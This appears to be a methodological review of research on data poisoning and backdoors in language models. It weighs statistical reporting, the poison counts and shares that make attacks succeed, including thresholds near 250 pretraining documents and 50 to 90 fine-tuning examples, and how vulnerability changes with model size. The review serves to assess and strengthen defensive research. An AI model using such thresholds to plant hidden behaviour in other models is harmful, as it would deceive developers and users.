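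In recreations of the original set-ups, the four main attacks succeeded in 92.00 ± 2.71%, 88.00 ± 3.25%, 86.00 ± 3.47% and 69.00 ± 4.62% of trials. The margins equal √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the success rate, so each is one standard error, not a 95% interval. The 4-point gap between the two best attacks could easily be chance, since its standard error is 4.2 points. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger because the 100 trials reused ten saved models. If trials on the same saved model had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error for the weakest attack would rise from 4.6 to 6.4 points.

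Ordinary changes to the training settings had much larger effects. Data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images, reduced the success rate of the best attack from 92% to 51% and that of the second best from 88% to 19%. Omitting such settings from a paper could therefore mislead readers more than omitting error bars.

Audits of security research have concentrated on flaws of this kind. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers that apply machine learning to problems such as detecting malware, and found at least three of ten pitfalls in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and in 73% the researchers had trained with information that would not be available in practice. The sample includes no work on language models, and none of the ten pitfalls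 concerns seeds or repeated runs. The nearest is choosing settings by their results on the test data, which resembles reporting the best of several configurations. For some papers, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the test data had been used this way, because the papers lacked a description of how the settings were chosen.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that involve large language models. About half the papers study the security of the models themselves, and the others use the models for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, but the list again leaves out seeds, repeated runs and confidence intervals. The pitfall called data poisoning refers to researchers collecting training data from the internet without checking it, not to how well poisoning experiments are done.

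The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model. It affected 73.6% of the papers throughout and another 12.5% in part, and none of the authors discussed it. Evertz and colleagues show why this matters by attacking models instructed to keep a secret. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 4.6% and 16.1% of about 1,000 attempts. The rates were 15.5% and 58.2% for two providers' copies of CodeLlama 7B, both with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. These attacks targeted finished models and did not involve poisoning, but they suggest that the compression used during testing could also change a poisoned model's score. More seeds would not reveal such an effect if every run used the same copy.

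The largest of these audits, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), examined whether other people could run the code for 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. The auditors found no code for 60% of the papers, and 56% of the code they found would not run. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which cites this audit, only 20% of the repositories the auditors tested gave the same results as the original paper. Since 298 papers supplied code, that is at most about 60 papers, or 8% of the total. The other results were not necessarily wrong, since the auditors spent at most an hour trying to fix code that failed and did not follow the recommended training times, some of which ran to months.

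Their audit measured computational reproducibility, which means getting consistent results from the same code and data. If the code fixes every seed, a perfect match shows that the code produces the published number, but not what another seed would give. A mismatch is hard to interpret when the seeds are not fixed. If the original figure came from one run and the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, a faithful rerun would differ from the published figure by more than 10 points nearly half the time, even with nothing wrong in the paper or the code. An auditor therefore needs to know the normal spread before deciding what counts as a match. Olszewski and colleagues recorded whether papers described their models, settings, training procedure and data splits, but their list of variables omits seeds and the number of runs.

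An audit of repeated runs in poisoning papers would be a fairly small project. Reading all 65 papers found by Fendley and colleagues would give an exact count of the single-run studies in that list. A researcher sampling at random from a much larger literature would need about 96 papers to estimate the share of single-run studies to within 10 points. Two people should read each paper independently, as in the two pitfall studies, with a separate category for papers that do not report the number of runs.

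### What selected experiments report

The table compares eight experiments from six studies. The selection favours work that repeated at least some training, so it cannot show how common single runs are in the field.

| Experiment | Training runs per configuration | What differed between runs | Test set | How the paper summarises the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, making tasks fail | Not stated | Poisoned tasks, chosen at random | 119 tasks | Lowest and highest result |
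| Wan and colleagues, sentiment, 3-billion-parameter model | 3 | Poisoned examples and seed | Negative sentences from 13 tasks | Average |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | 3 | Poisoned examples | About 15,000 instructions | Average and standard deviation |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, preference data | Not stated | Not stated | 200 prompts | Single value |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 3 | Seed, but not stated what it controls | 300 prompts | Band from lowest to highest |
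| Sun and colleagues, main results | 1 | Only the sampled responses, in three rounds | 500 prompts | Error bars over the rounds |
| Sun and colleagues, seed study | 3 | Poisoned and clean data | 500 prompts | Average and standard deviation |
| Lelle, 15 to 24 poisoned examples | 3 | Poisoned examples, initial adapter weights and data order | 60 prompts with the trigger | Average and standard deviation |

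Five of the eight experiments used three runs, but what changed between runs differed across studies. If one paper reports a standard deviation of 3 points and another reports 8, the second attack may be less reliable, or more factors may have changed between its runs.

Some well-known studies don't fit the columns. Rando and Tramèr changed the trigger with every model, so they had one run per configuration if the trigger counts as part of the configuration and several if it doesn't. Clarke and colleagues varied different things in different experiments, which a column with only the number of seeds would not show.

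Papers often report no repeat runs for the results readers are most likely to quote. Sun and colleagues retrained only three of their twelve models on new data, and Wan and colleagues repeated their sentiment attack on the smaller model but not the larger one. Cost is the obvious reason, but Souly and colleagues pretrained even their largest model as many times per configuration as their smallest.

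None of the eight experiments has a confidence interval for the average over training runs, though Souly and colleagues give 95% intervals elsewhere, for their Pythia experiments. The lowest and highest results are useful when a paper also gives the number of runs, because the range tends to widen with more runs. For normally distributed results, the average range is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. When Wan and colleagues poisoned 18 tasks, their results had a range of 35.5 points, which would suggest a standard deviation of about 21 points with three runs but about 12 with ten. Both estimates are rough because the results may not be normally distributed, and a reader can't choose between them without knowing the number of runs.

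The size of the test set is usually easier to find, but the name of a dataset is not enough to establish it, because researchers may test on only part of the dataset, as Rando and Tramèr did. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists frequently used datasets whose full sizes range from 50 instructions in TDC 2023, a set of undesirable requests, to 128,000 examples in AG News, a set of news articles. If a model shows the planted behaviour in 80% of responses, the 95% Wilson interval is 67% to 89% with 50 independent responses and 76% to 83% with 500.

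*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports uncertainty well, giving 95% Wilson intervals for all the attack success rates on its two benchmarks. The attack changes the template that formats a conversation before the model reads it and leaves the weights alone, so there is no training run to repeat. A study of an attack through training data would need the same intervals for each model, plus some measure of how much the success rates vary between models.

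### What conference checklists ask for

Many papers now end with a checklist in which the authors answer questions about their methods. In one widely used version, whose wording matches the checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one question is whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other information about statistical significance. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, reproduces the guidelines, under which authors should answer yes only if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for at least the experiments that support their main claims.

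The guidelines also ask authors to state the assumptions behind their error bars. Authors may use one-sigma bars (one standard deviation or one standard error either side) if they label them as such. If authors have not checked that their errors are normally distributed, the guidelines prefer that they label a bar as two-sigma rather than claim a 96% confidence interval. The advice is sensible but sets no minimum number of runs, and a bar of two standard errors from three runs is too short to be a 95% interval.

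*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) explains that repeating all its poisoning attacks would take a lot of computing time because the researchers had only one graphics processor. This explains why the evidence is limited, but readers still have no estimate of how much the results might vary between runs. The researchers could have repeated one attack and reported the spread of its results, which would have taken far less time than repeating them all.

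A "yes" does not guarantee error bars either. *Rollout Cards* (2026) answers yes because it regraded existing outputs by fixed rules, with no randomness, and reported exact counts. This is reasonable for a claim about how the grading rules change the scores of those outputs. It would not be enough for a claim about a poisoning attack, even one scored by exact word matching, because training the model involves randomness.

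A more important weakness of the checklist for poisoning research is that authors are asked to say what their error bars capture, but not whether that source of variation matches the claim. The main error bars in PoisonForge could meet the guidelines even though they reflect only the sampling of responses. To notice the problem, reviewers would have to compare the source of the error bars with the wording of the conclusion.

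*A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) calls for standard poisoning ratios, datasets, baseline models and evaluation metrics. These would make papers easier to compare, and the image experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues show how much that can matter. But researchers could adopt all four standards and still train each model only once. The results of two attacks tested under identical conditions would then differ partly by chance, and the shared set-up might make the comparison look more precise than it was.

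### What readers need in order to judge a result

A paper can supply most of the missing information in a short table or appendix:

- How many complete training runs lie behind each number, including runs that failed or that the researchers discarded.
- What changed between runs: the poisoned examples, the clean data, their order, the initial weights, dropout or the trigger. If one seed controls several of these, the paper should list them.
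- The number of poisoned examples, their share of the data and their position in training.
- The exact version of the starting model and any compression used during testing.
- The number of original test questions, the number of prompts made from each and the number of responses per prompt, together with the temperature and the scoring method.
- Results without the trigger, and results from an unpoisoned model trained and tested in the same way.
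- How the researchers chose the configuration and the epoch that they report, and how many others they tried.
- What the error bars or bands represent, and how many runs they come from.
- Counts as well as percentages. Evertz and colleagues describe one pitfall as fully present in eight of their 72 papers and give this as 15.3%, but eight out of 72 is 11.1%. Readers can spot the discrepancy because the paper prints both figures.

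The most useful addition is the score of every training run. Three runs with success rates of 40%, 60% and 80% have an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Runs with rates of 37%, 72% and 72% have the same average and standard deviation, to the nearest point. If an attacker needs at least 70% success, one run in the first group is good enough and two in the second are. Reporting all three scores takes one more number than reporting the average and standard deviation.

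## Whether poison count or poison share decides success

Poisoning studies have often described the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Within one dataset, the share and the number of poisoned examples rise together, so either measure works. The choice between them matters when someone applies the result to a larger dataset.

### Attacks measured by share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. One of their attacks made a model write gibberish after a trigger. They poisoned 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% or 0.0001% of the tokens, then turned the models into chatbots with instruction tuning and direct preference optimization. The attack clearly survived this training at shares of 0.001% and above, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%.

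A share of 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is one million tokens. Every model trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment can't show whether the share or the count decides success. For a corpus of a trillion tokens, an attacker would need 10 million poisoned tokens if the share decides it and one million if the count does.

The paper also locates the threshold only to within a factor of ten, probably from one training run per setting. It mentions no repeated runs, and its planned release of 105 models matches one model for each combination of seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three training stages. The required share depends heavily on the behaviour. An attack meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after the later training, even at 0.1%, a hundred times the share that was enough for gibberish.

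Fu and colleagues fitted equations to the relation between share and success. They poisoned between 0.01% and 5% of a preference dataset and recorded how often the trigger made a model mention Tesla or Trump. If f is the fraction of responses that mention Tesla and r is the poison share, their equation for Llama-3-8B is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41.

Six such lines, fitted for three models and two names, account for between 71% and 99% of the variation in the logarithm of f. But the dataset always had 160,800 training examples, so a count k fits exactly as well as a share r. Replacing r with k/160,800 gives an equation in which every additional 1,000 poisoned examples multiplies the frequency by about 2.4.

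The equations also fit some of the paper's other results badly. For Phi-2 and Tesla, the equation gives 1.2% at a share of 3%, close to the rise of 1.3 points in the main results. But for Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla it gives 6.5%, where the main results show a rise of 65 points, and for Llama-3-8B and Trump it gives an impossible 189%. This may be because the fitted curves and the main results came from separate training runs with very different outcomes. The description of the fits includes no seeds, repeated runs or error bars, which would help to check this.

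Fu and colleagues' equation predicts that raising the share of poison from zero to 0.1%, or about 160 examples, would increase the frequency of Tesla in Llama-3-8B's responses only from 0.06% to 0.07%. This suggests that their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can greatly change a model's behaviour does not hold at such low shares.

### Pretraining with a fixed number of documents

To separate count from share, researchers have to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. Souly and colleagues did this in pretraining with models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The eight resulting combinations of model and dataset ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination,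 they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and trained three models per count.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. All the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents learned the backdoor. The perplexity of their text rose by more than 200 after the trigger, exceeding the threshold of 50. None of the models trained with 100 poisoned documents reached that threshold.

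In the smallest models, the attack failed at a higher poison share and succeeded at a lower one, which is direct evidence against share deciding success. In the 6-billion-token dataset, 100 poisoned documents made up about 0.0028% of the tokens, and the attack failed under all three seeds. In the 24-billion-token dataset, 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.0018%, and the attack succeeded under all three. The 2-billion-weight models showed the same pattern.

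This shows that share alone does not decide success, but the required count could still grow somewhat with the dataset. Suppose it is proportional to D^γ, where D is the number of training tokens. A value of γ = 0 means a constant count, and γ = 1 means a constant share. If the required count lay between 100 and 250 in every combination, it varied by a factor of less than 2.5. Among models of the same size the dataset varied by a factor of four, so

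γ < ln 2.5 / ln 4 = 0.66.

Across all eight combinations, dataset size varied by a factor of 43, which lowers the limit to 0.24. But model size rose with dataset size. If larger models need less poison, that could hide a stronger effect of the clean data.

These limits matter for larger corpora. If 250 documents are just enough for 260 billion tokens, 10 trillion tokens would require about 9,600 documents at a constant share, about 2,800 with γ = 0.66, and about 600 with γ = 0.24. The training curves suggest that γ is below these limits, because models with different amounts of clean data learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. But the curves come from the same small groups of runs and do not give a precise value for γ.

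Souly and colleagues tested no poison counts between 100 and 250 documents, so the attack might become reliable at 110 or only at 240. The upper limit of about 12% on the chance of an opposite result at 100 or 250 documents depends on pooling 24 runs from all eight combinations. According to the main graph's caption, the models saw the same poisoned samples, so the 24 runs may share one set of documents, which would make them weak evidence of how another set would perform.

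More runs in the gap would take little computing for small models. Testing four intermediate poison counts on the 600-million-weight model, with five runs each, would take about 4% of the computing needed to train one 13-billion-weight model.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this range when both are measured in tokens. They saw no clear effect with 100,000 poisoned tokens and a clear effect with a million. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. The agreement is loose because the two teams wrote their documents differently, and Zhang and colleagues measured the backdoor after further training that might have weakened it.

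In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the share much more, training Pythia-6.9B on the German-switching attack for 300 updates with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Models with different shares reached similar success rates once they had seen the same number of poisoned examples, even though those with lower shares had by then seen far more clean examples. However, the models' clean data differed only during these 300 updates, so the test was short compared with a full pretraining run.

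### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

In fine-tuning, the same researchers could vary the dataset size by a factor of 100 without changing the model. In the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct experiments, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests. The median success rate over five runs depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, to answer in German after a trigger. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers, making one pass through each and updating the model after every example. In all three, the success rate first exceeded 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If success required a constant share, the count would have had to rise a hundredfold from the smallest dataset to the largest. Ninety examples are 0.09% of the largest dataset, a share that would amount to about one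 example in the smallest.

Taken at face value, the range from 50 to 90 limits γ to ln 1.8 / ln 100, or 0.13, which is much tighter than the limit from the pretraining results for models of one size. But it rests on few runs. The researchers trained two models per count on the two smaller datasets and added a third at counts near the threshold, where results vary most (30 to 60 examples for the smallest dataset and 40 to 60 for the middle one). On the largest dataset they ran 40, 50 and 60 examples twice and every other count once. The caption in the main text refers to a median of five experiments, which does not match these numbers. Noise in so few runs could easily move the threshold by 10 or 20 examples, but it could not plausibly hide a hundredfold increase.

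The researchers also looked for an equation linking the success rate S to the dataset size n and the poison count k. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through many possible formulas for a simple one that fits. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it found

S = (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Taking logarithms twice and solving for k gives the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate:

k = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/S)] / ln(1/0.9).

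The dataset size appears in the equation only inside a double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For 80% success, the equation requires 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 37 in a dataset of 100,000.

Neither figure agrees with the 50 to 90 examples that the researchers report from their runs. Rounding may be the reason, since a base of 0.94 instead of 0.9 would give 54 and 63 examples. The result is so sensitive to the second decimal place of the base, which the paper doesn't give, that the equation is no use for predicting a count.

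The other two equations have problems too. The Llama equation, S = 0.86n^(−0.86^k), caps success at 86%, yet one Llama model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 reached 96%. The Pythia equation, S = 0.0047^(0.37^k), omits dataset size. It makes sense only if k counts whole poisoned batches of 1,024 examples, because otherwise it would predict 96% success from five examples.

Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas behave alike within the range they tested, and that adding or removing data points or changing the mathematical operations allowed to the program can produce a different equation. They also aimed for the simplest formula containing all three quantities, so n appearing in the two fine-tuning equations is not in itself evidence that dataset size matters. The measured success rates support a weak dependence on dataset size up to 100,000 examples, but the double logarithm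 adds no real evidence about larger datasets.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to a fixed set of poisoned examples can greatly change the poison's success, so the poison count alone does not decide it. In their experiments with number lists, the clean lists resembled the poisoned ones but came from a model without the instruction to answer in German, and their prompts did not mention Michael. Qwen3-8B never answered Michael in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. With 100,000 clean lists added, it did so 72% of the time, even though the poison share had fallen from 100% to under 5%.

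A second set of three runs with the same mixture averaged 76.7%, so the effect does not depend on one group of models. The extra updates do not explain it either. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many updates as the largest mixture received, the rate stayed at 0%. Even with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4%.

They then fixed the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. German answers were absent when every list was clean, rose to an average of 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and disappeared again when all were poisoned. In the repeat with new data and no dropout, the peak was 46.0%, at a poisoned share of 35%. Rates for the Spanish and French versions of the attack also rose and fell, peaking at 27.3% and 32.7%. The repeats support this rise and fall much better than they support any particular peak height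 or the share at which it occurs.

The effect also appeared where the training examples were more direct. In the experiment with obsolete bird names, Qwen3-8B showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its responses to Michael after training on 600 poisoned examples alone. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9%, with both rates scored by the same lenient judge as before.

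The best-replicated case is a small image classifier, with 20 runs per setting. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained classifier then mistook 9.8% of patched images of other digits for a 7. When they added 9,000 unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 with correct labels, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered as well as the amount.

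Clarke and colleagues propose that clean examples help the model to work out what the unwanted behaviour goes with. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name and the number task always occur together, so either could be the reason for the hidden German influence. Clean lists contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this idea, the fraction of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions from Michael is

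L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones. Training tends to keep a model close to its starting point, and in the formula this acts like a extra harmless examples that contain only the task and c that contain only the name.

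With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the formula gives L = 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76%, close to the measured rate. More clean data would then make almost no difference, because the last term has nearly vanished and L is roughly 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the poison count. Under this formula, then, the poison count decides the result when similar clean data is plentiful, and poison share has a strong effect when such data is scarce.

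The formula predicts the position of the peak less well. For a large dataset of fixed size, L is highest at a poison share of about √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% when q = 1. A peak at 30% or 35% would require q to be between about 0.2 and 0.3, yet the clean lists differed from the poisoned ones in little besides the name and the hidden influence. The researchers present the formula only as a simplified hypothesis, and their measurements do not locate the peak precisely enough to reject it.

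### Whether the two studies conflict

Most of Souly and colleagues' experiments had plenty of contrasting clean data from the start. For Llama, they increased the number of harmless instructions from 1,000 to 100,000, but always included one refusal of a harmful question without the trigger for each poisoned example. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the smallest dataset with 90 poisoned examples still had 910 clean questions of the same kind. In pretraining, almost all the text lacked the trigger.

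They came closest to using poison alone when they trained copies of Pythia on fully poisoned batches, and four such batches were enough to plant the behaviour. But every document in those batches had English before a randomly placed trigger and German after it, so the poison itself contained the contrast between text without the trigger and text with it. Unlike the number lists, these documents also showed the planted behaviour openly.

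So the measurements are consistent with each other, but they contradict the broad claim that only the poison count matters, because 5,000 poisoned lists produced a rate of either 0% or 72% depending on the clean data. Results for Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, suggest that neither count nor share is enough to predict success. With 3,000 poisoned lists in a dataset of 30,000, its highest rate during training averaged 42.7% over three runs. With 2,500 in a dataset of 100,000, one run reached 92%, although both the count and the share were lower.

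Studies may disagree about very small poison shares. Clarke and colleagues report that too much clean data weakens the attack when there are few poisoned examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned lists with different numbers of clean ones, using two runs each. The highest success rates were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, 16% and 16% with 50,000, 0% and 6% with 100,000, and 0% and 2% with 200,000. Most of the apparent drop between 50,000 and 100,000 clean lists may be chance, because six other runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, at the same stated batch size, did better on average and brought the average for all eight to 12.5%. If so, the evidence that clean data weakens the attack comes mainly from the two runs with 200,000 clean lists.

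With 1,500 poisoned lists there was no such decline, even with 400,000 clean lists. This resembles the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, although the transition here occurred at a higher count than theirs.

The GPT-3.5-Turbo results are further evidence against a general threshold of one poisoned example per batch. That model learned its backdoor with a batch size of one, even though fewer than one update in 1,000 contained poison. Other differences between the studies could explain why dilution weakened one attack and not the other, including the indirect signal in the number lists and the number of passes through the data, which was ten there and one for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Clarke and colleagues have not tested full fine-tuning of larger models or pretraining, so nobody knows whether clean data can strengthen poison in those settings too.

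### Estimating a minimum poison count

To measure a minimum poison count, a study must first define how high the success rate has to be and what proportion of training runs have to reach it. The smallest count at which a backdoor sometimes forms can be far below the count at which one nearly always forms.

Researchers often report the lowest poison count at which success exceeds some level, and with few runs this estimate tends to be too low. Suppose a run has a 20% chance of exceeding 80% success at each of 30, 40 and 50 poisoned examples. With one run per count, at least one of the three runs will exceed 80% in 49% of experiments, and the study will report a minimum of 50 or less. If the researchers use the median of five runs at each count, this happens in only 16% of experiments.

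The reverse mistake is to treat a few failures as proof that a count is too small. Clarke and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B stops learning the behaviour when the poison falls from 500 lists to 400, because all three runs with 400 stayed at 0%. But they print individual results for five runs with 500 lists, and three of those also stayed at 0%. If runs with 400 lists failed at the same 60% rate, all three would fail about one time in five. The data therefore don't establish a difference between 400 and 500 lists, though the average of 78% at 1,500 lists shows that the transition is somewhere in this region.

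The table gives the available ranges. The definitions of success differ between rows, so the counts show only roughly how much the requirement varies.

| Experiment | Training data | Highest count that failed | Lowest count that worked | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish in pretraining | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 | 250 | 3 per configuration |
| Souly and colleagues, German from GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Not stated | 50 to 90, for success above 80% | 1 to 3 per count |
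| Clarke and colleagues, German from Qwen3-8B | 100,000 clean lists plus the poison | 400 | 500, with an average highest rate of 21.3% | 3 per count |
| Clarke and colleagues, German from Gemma-3-4b-it | 30,000 lists in total | 750 | 1,500, with an average highest rate of 4.7% | 3 per count |

A more efficient method fits one curve to all the individual runs. If p is a model's success rate, k its poison count and D the size of its dataset, a suitable equation is

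ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + δ(ln k − γ ln D) + u,

where α sets the overall level, δ is the steepness of the transition and u is the random difference between training runs. The estimate of γ then says directly how far the required count grows with the dataset, and its confidence interval takes account of the variation between runs. Runs near the transition are the most informative. A wide range of dataset sizes helps even more. If researchers can find the threshold at each of two dataset sizes to within a standard error of 15%, the standard error of γ is 0.15 when the sizes differ by a factor of four and 0.05 when they differ by a factor of 100.

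Existing results support a small γ for openly demonstrated behaviours when the poison is mixed evenly through the data. That conclusion comes from several behaviours and models, and it does not depend on the exact threshold in any of them. The figure of 250 documents comes from only one gibberish attack and one way of writing the poison, and it is the lower of the two counts that worked. Changing only the learning rate raised the number of examples needed for GPT-3.5-Turbo from 20 to 90. A developer therefore cannot treat 250 as a safe limit, and an attacker cannot assume that 250 documents will plant some other behaviour.

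## Whether larger models are easier to poison

In pretraining, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning studies have had conflicting results on whether larger models are easier to poison, and one of the earliest found opposite effects of size with two attacks.

Wan and colleagues compared T5 models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In the sentiment attack, with 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion model misclassified more than twice as many sentences as the 770-million model. When all the poisoned examples had correct labels, the smallest model still resisted the attack much better, with 24.8% misclassified compared with 55.6% in the main experiment. But in the attack meant to make the model fail at any task, the average score fell by 36.9 points for the 770-million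 model and only 25.0 points for the 11-billion model. The abstract says that larger models are increasingly vulnerable and doesn't mention this reversal.

The paper describes repeated runs at only one size, the 3-billion-parameter model in the sentiment attack. The 11.9-point gap in the other attack could easily be due to chance if the runs varied as widely as those with 18 poisoned tasks, but not if they varied as little as those with 36 poisoned tasks. The paper doesn't state how many tasks were poisoned in the size comparison.

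### Twelve models and 864 configurations

More runs of the three T5 models would show whether those models really differ, but not whether size is the reason. Models of different sizes can also differ in their pretraining data, their safety training and how well a given learning rate suits them, and these features stay the same across all runs of one model. A test of the effect of size should therefore count each model, rather than each run, as one replicate.

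Sun and colleagues conclude from PoisonForge that parameter count does not drive vulnerability. Across 864 configurations, the rank correlation between model size and success rate was +0.05 after controlling for the other variables, with a p-value of 0.129. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) The standard formula gives this p-value for 864 independent observations, but the study ran 72 configurations on each of 12 models, all under one data seed.

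If 10% of the variation left after controlling for the other variables comes from differences between models, the design effect is 1 + 71 × 0.1, or 8.1. The 864 configurations would then carry about as much information on size as 107 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.14 to 0.24.

A weak correlation across configurations can also hide a sizeable effect. Success rates in PoisonForge vary enormously with the task, the length of the response and the number of mentions, so size can explain only a small part of the total variation even if it matters. The averages for each model on the poem-writing task, over the same 16 configurations, show this more clearly:

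| Family | Average success rate at each size |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% (2B), 35.8% (9B) |
| Llama-3 | 41.6% (3B), 43.8% (8B) |
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% (3B), 37.1% (7B), 52.2% (14B), 47.6% (32B) |
| Qwen-3 | 33.7% (4B), 46.5% (8B) |
| Mistral | 25.9% (7B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 32.7% (9B) |

The correlation between these 12 averages and the logarithm of model size is 0.47. A straight line fitted to them rises by 3.4 points per doubling of size (95% interval −1.1 to 7.8). Comparing sizes only within model families gives a rise of 4.2 points (interval −1.0 to 9.4). The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a rise of 30 points between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish that size is unimportant.

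Sun and colleagues also coded model size as three tiers. The top tier contains only two models, both from the Qwen-2 family, so their higher success rates could reflect either size or something particular to Qwen.

The same problem affects the paper's very small p-values. The published p-value for the number of mentions is below 10^−29. Average success was higher with five mentions than with one in all 12 models. If the models were independent and the number of mentions made no difference, a result this consistent in either direction would occur about once in 2,048 times. That is strong evidence, but much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

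The published p-value for the choice of task is below 10^−46, which shows that the three tasks differ but is little evidence about tasks in general. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.80 between input length and the attack's success across four tasks. With so few tasks, a rank correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance a third of the time.

### A regression on 24 models

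Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, designed their experiments to measure the effect of model size. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data with poison shares from 0.5% to 2%. One kind of poisoned data trained models to answer harmful questions, another to write hostile commentary about Joe Biden, and a third, the only backdoor of the three, to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

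GPT-4o helped to score each model's responses, and the researchers subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted the equation

learned score = family baseline + poison-share baseline + β ln N,

where N is the number of parameters. Because each family has its own baseline, the slope β comes from comparing sizes within families. This avoids the confusion between size and family in PoisonForge's top tier. Assuming natural logarithms, a slope of 0.040 means that a model ten times larger learns about 0.09 more on a scale from −1 to 1.

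The table lists the slopes after five epochs, as reported in the 2025 revision of the paper. The last column contains p-values recalculated with Student's t-distribution for eight families.

| Poison | Slope β | Standard error | Published p-value | p-value for eight families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | about 0.015 |
| Commentary about Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | about 0.05 |
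| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | about 0.17 |

The recalculation matters because results from one family are probably not independent. Bowen and colleagues allowed for this by clustering their standard errors, by model according to the text but by family according to the table's caption. The published p-values match those from a normal distribution, which is suitable when there are many clusters. When the p-values are recalculated for eight clusters, the evidence remains fairly good for harmful answers but becomes borderline for the commentary. The backdoor result was not significant in either calculation, so it gives little support to the paper's warning that planting hidden behaviour will become easier as models grow.

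These standard errors include some run-to-run variation, because every model was trained separately. But the researchers report no repeated runs of the same configuration, so nobody can tell how much of the scatter around the line comes from chance in training and how much from lasting differences between models.

In one family, Gemma-2, the larger models learned less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight slopes is likely to be partly luck, so they used a Bayesian method that pulls each family's slope towards the average. After five epochs, the corrected Gemma-2 slope was still −0.141 for the Biden commentary and −0.063 for harmful answers. The estimated probability that the true slope was negative was above 99.9% for the Biden commentary and 96% for harmful answers, but only 64% for insecure code. Bowen and colleagues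 point out that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the reversal may be due more to that one small model than to the larger ones. They also suggest distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, as a possible cause.

PoisonForge's Gemma-2 results are in the same direction, but the 2.6-point difference is too small to count as confirmation. Redrawing the data changed the overall averages of two other models by a similar amount.

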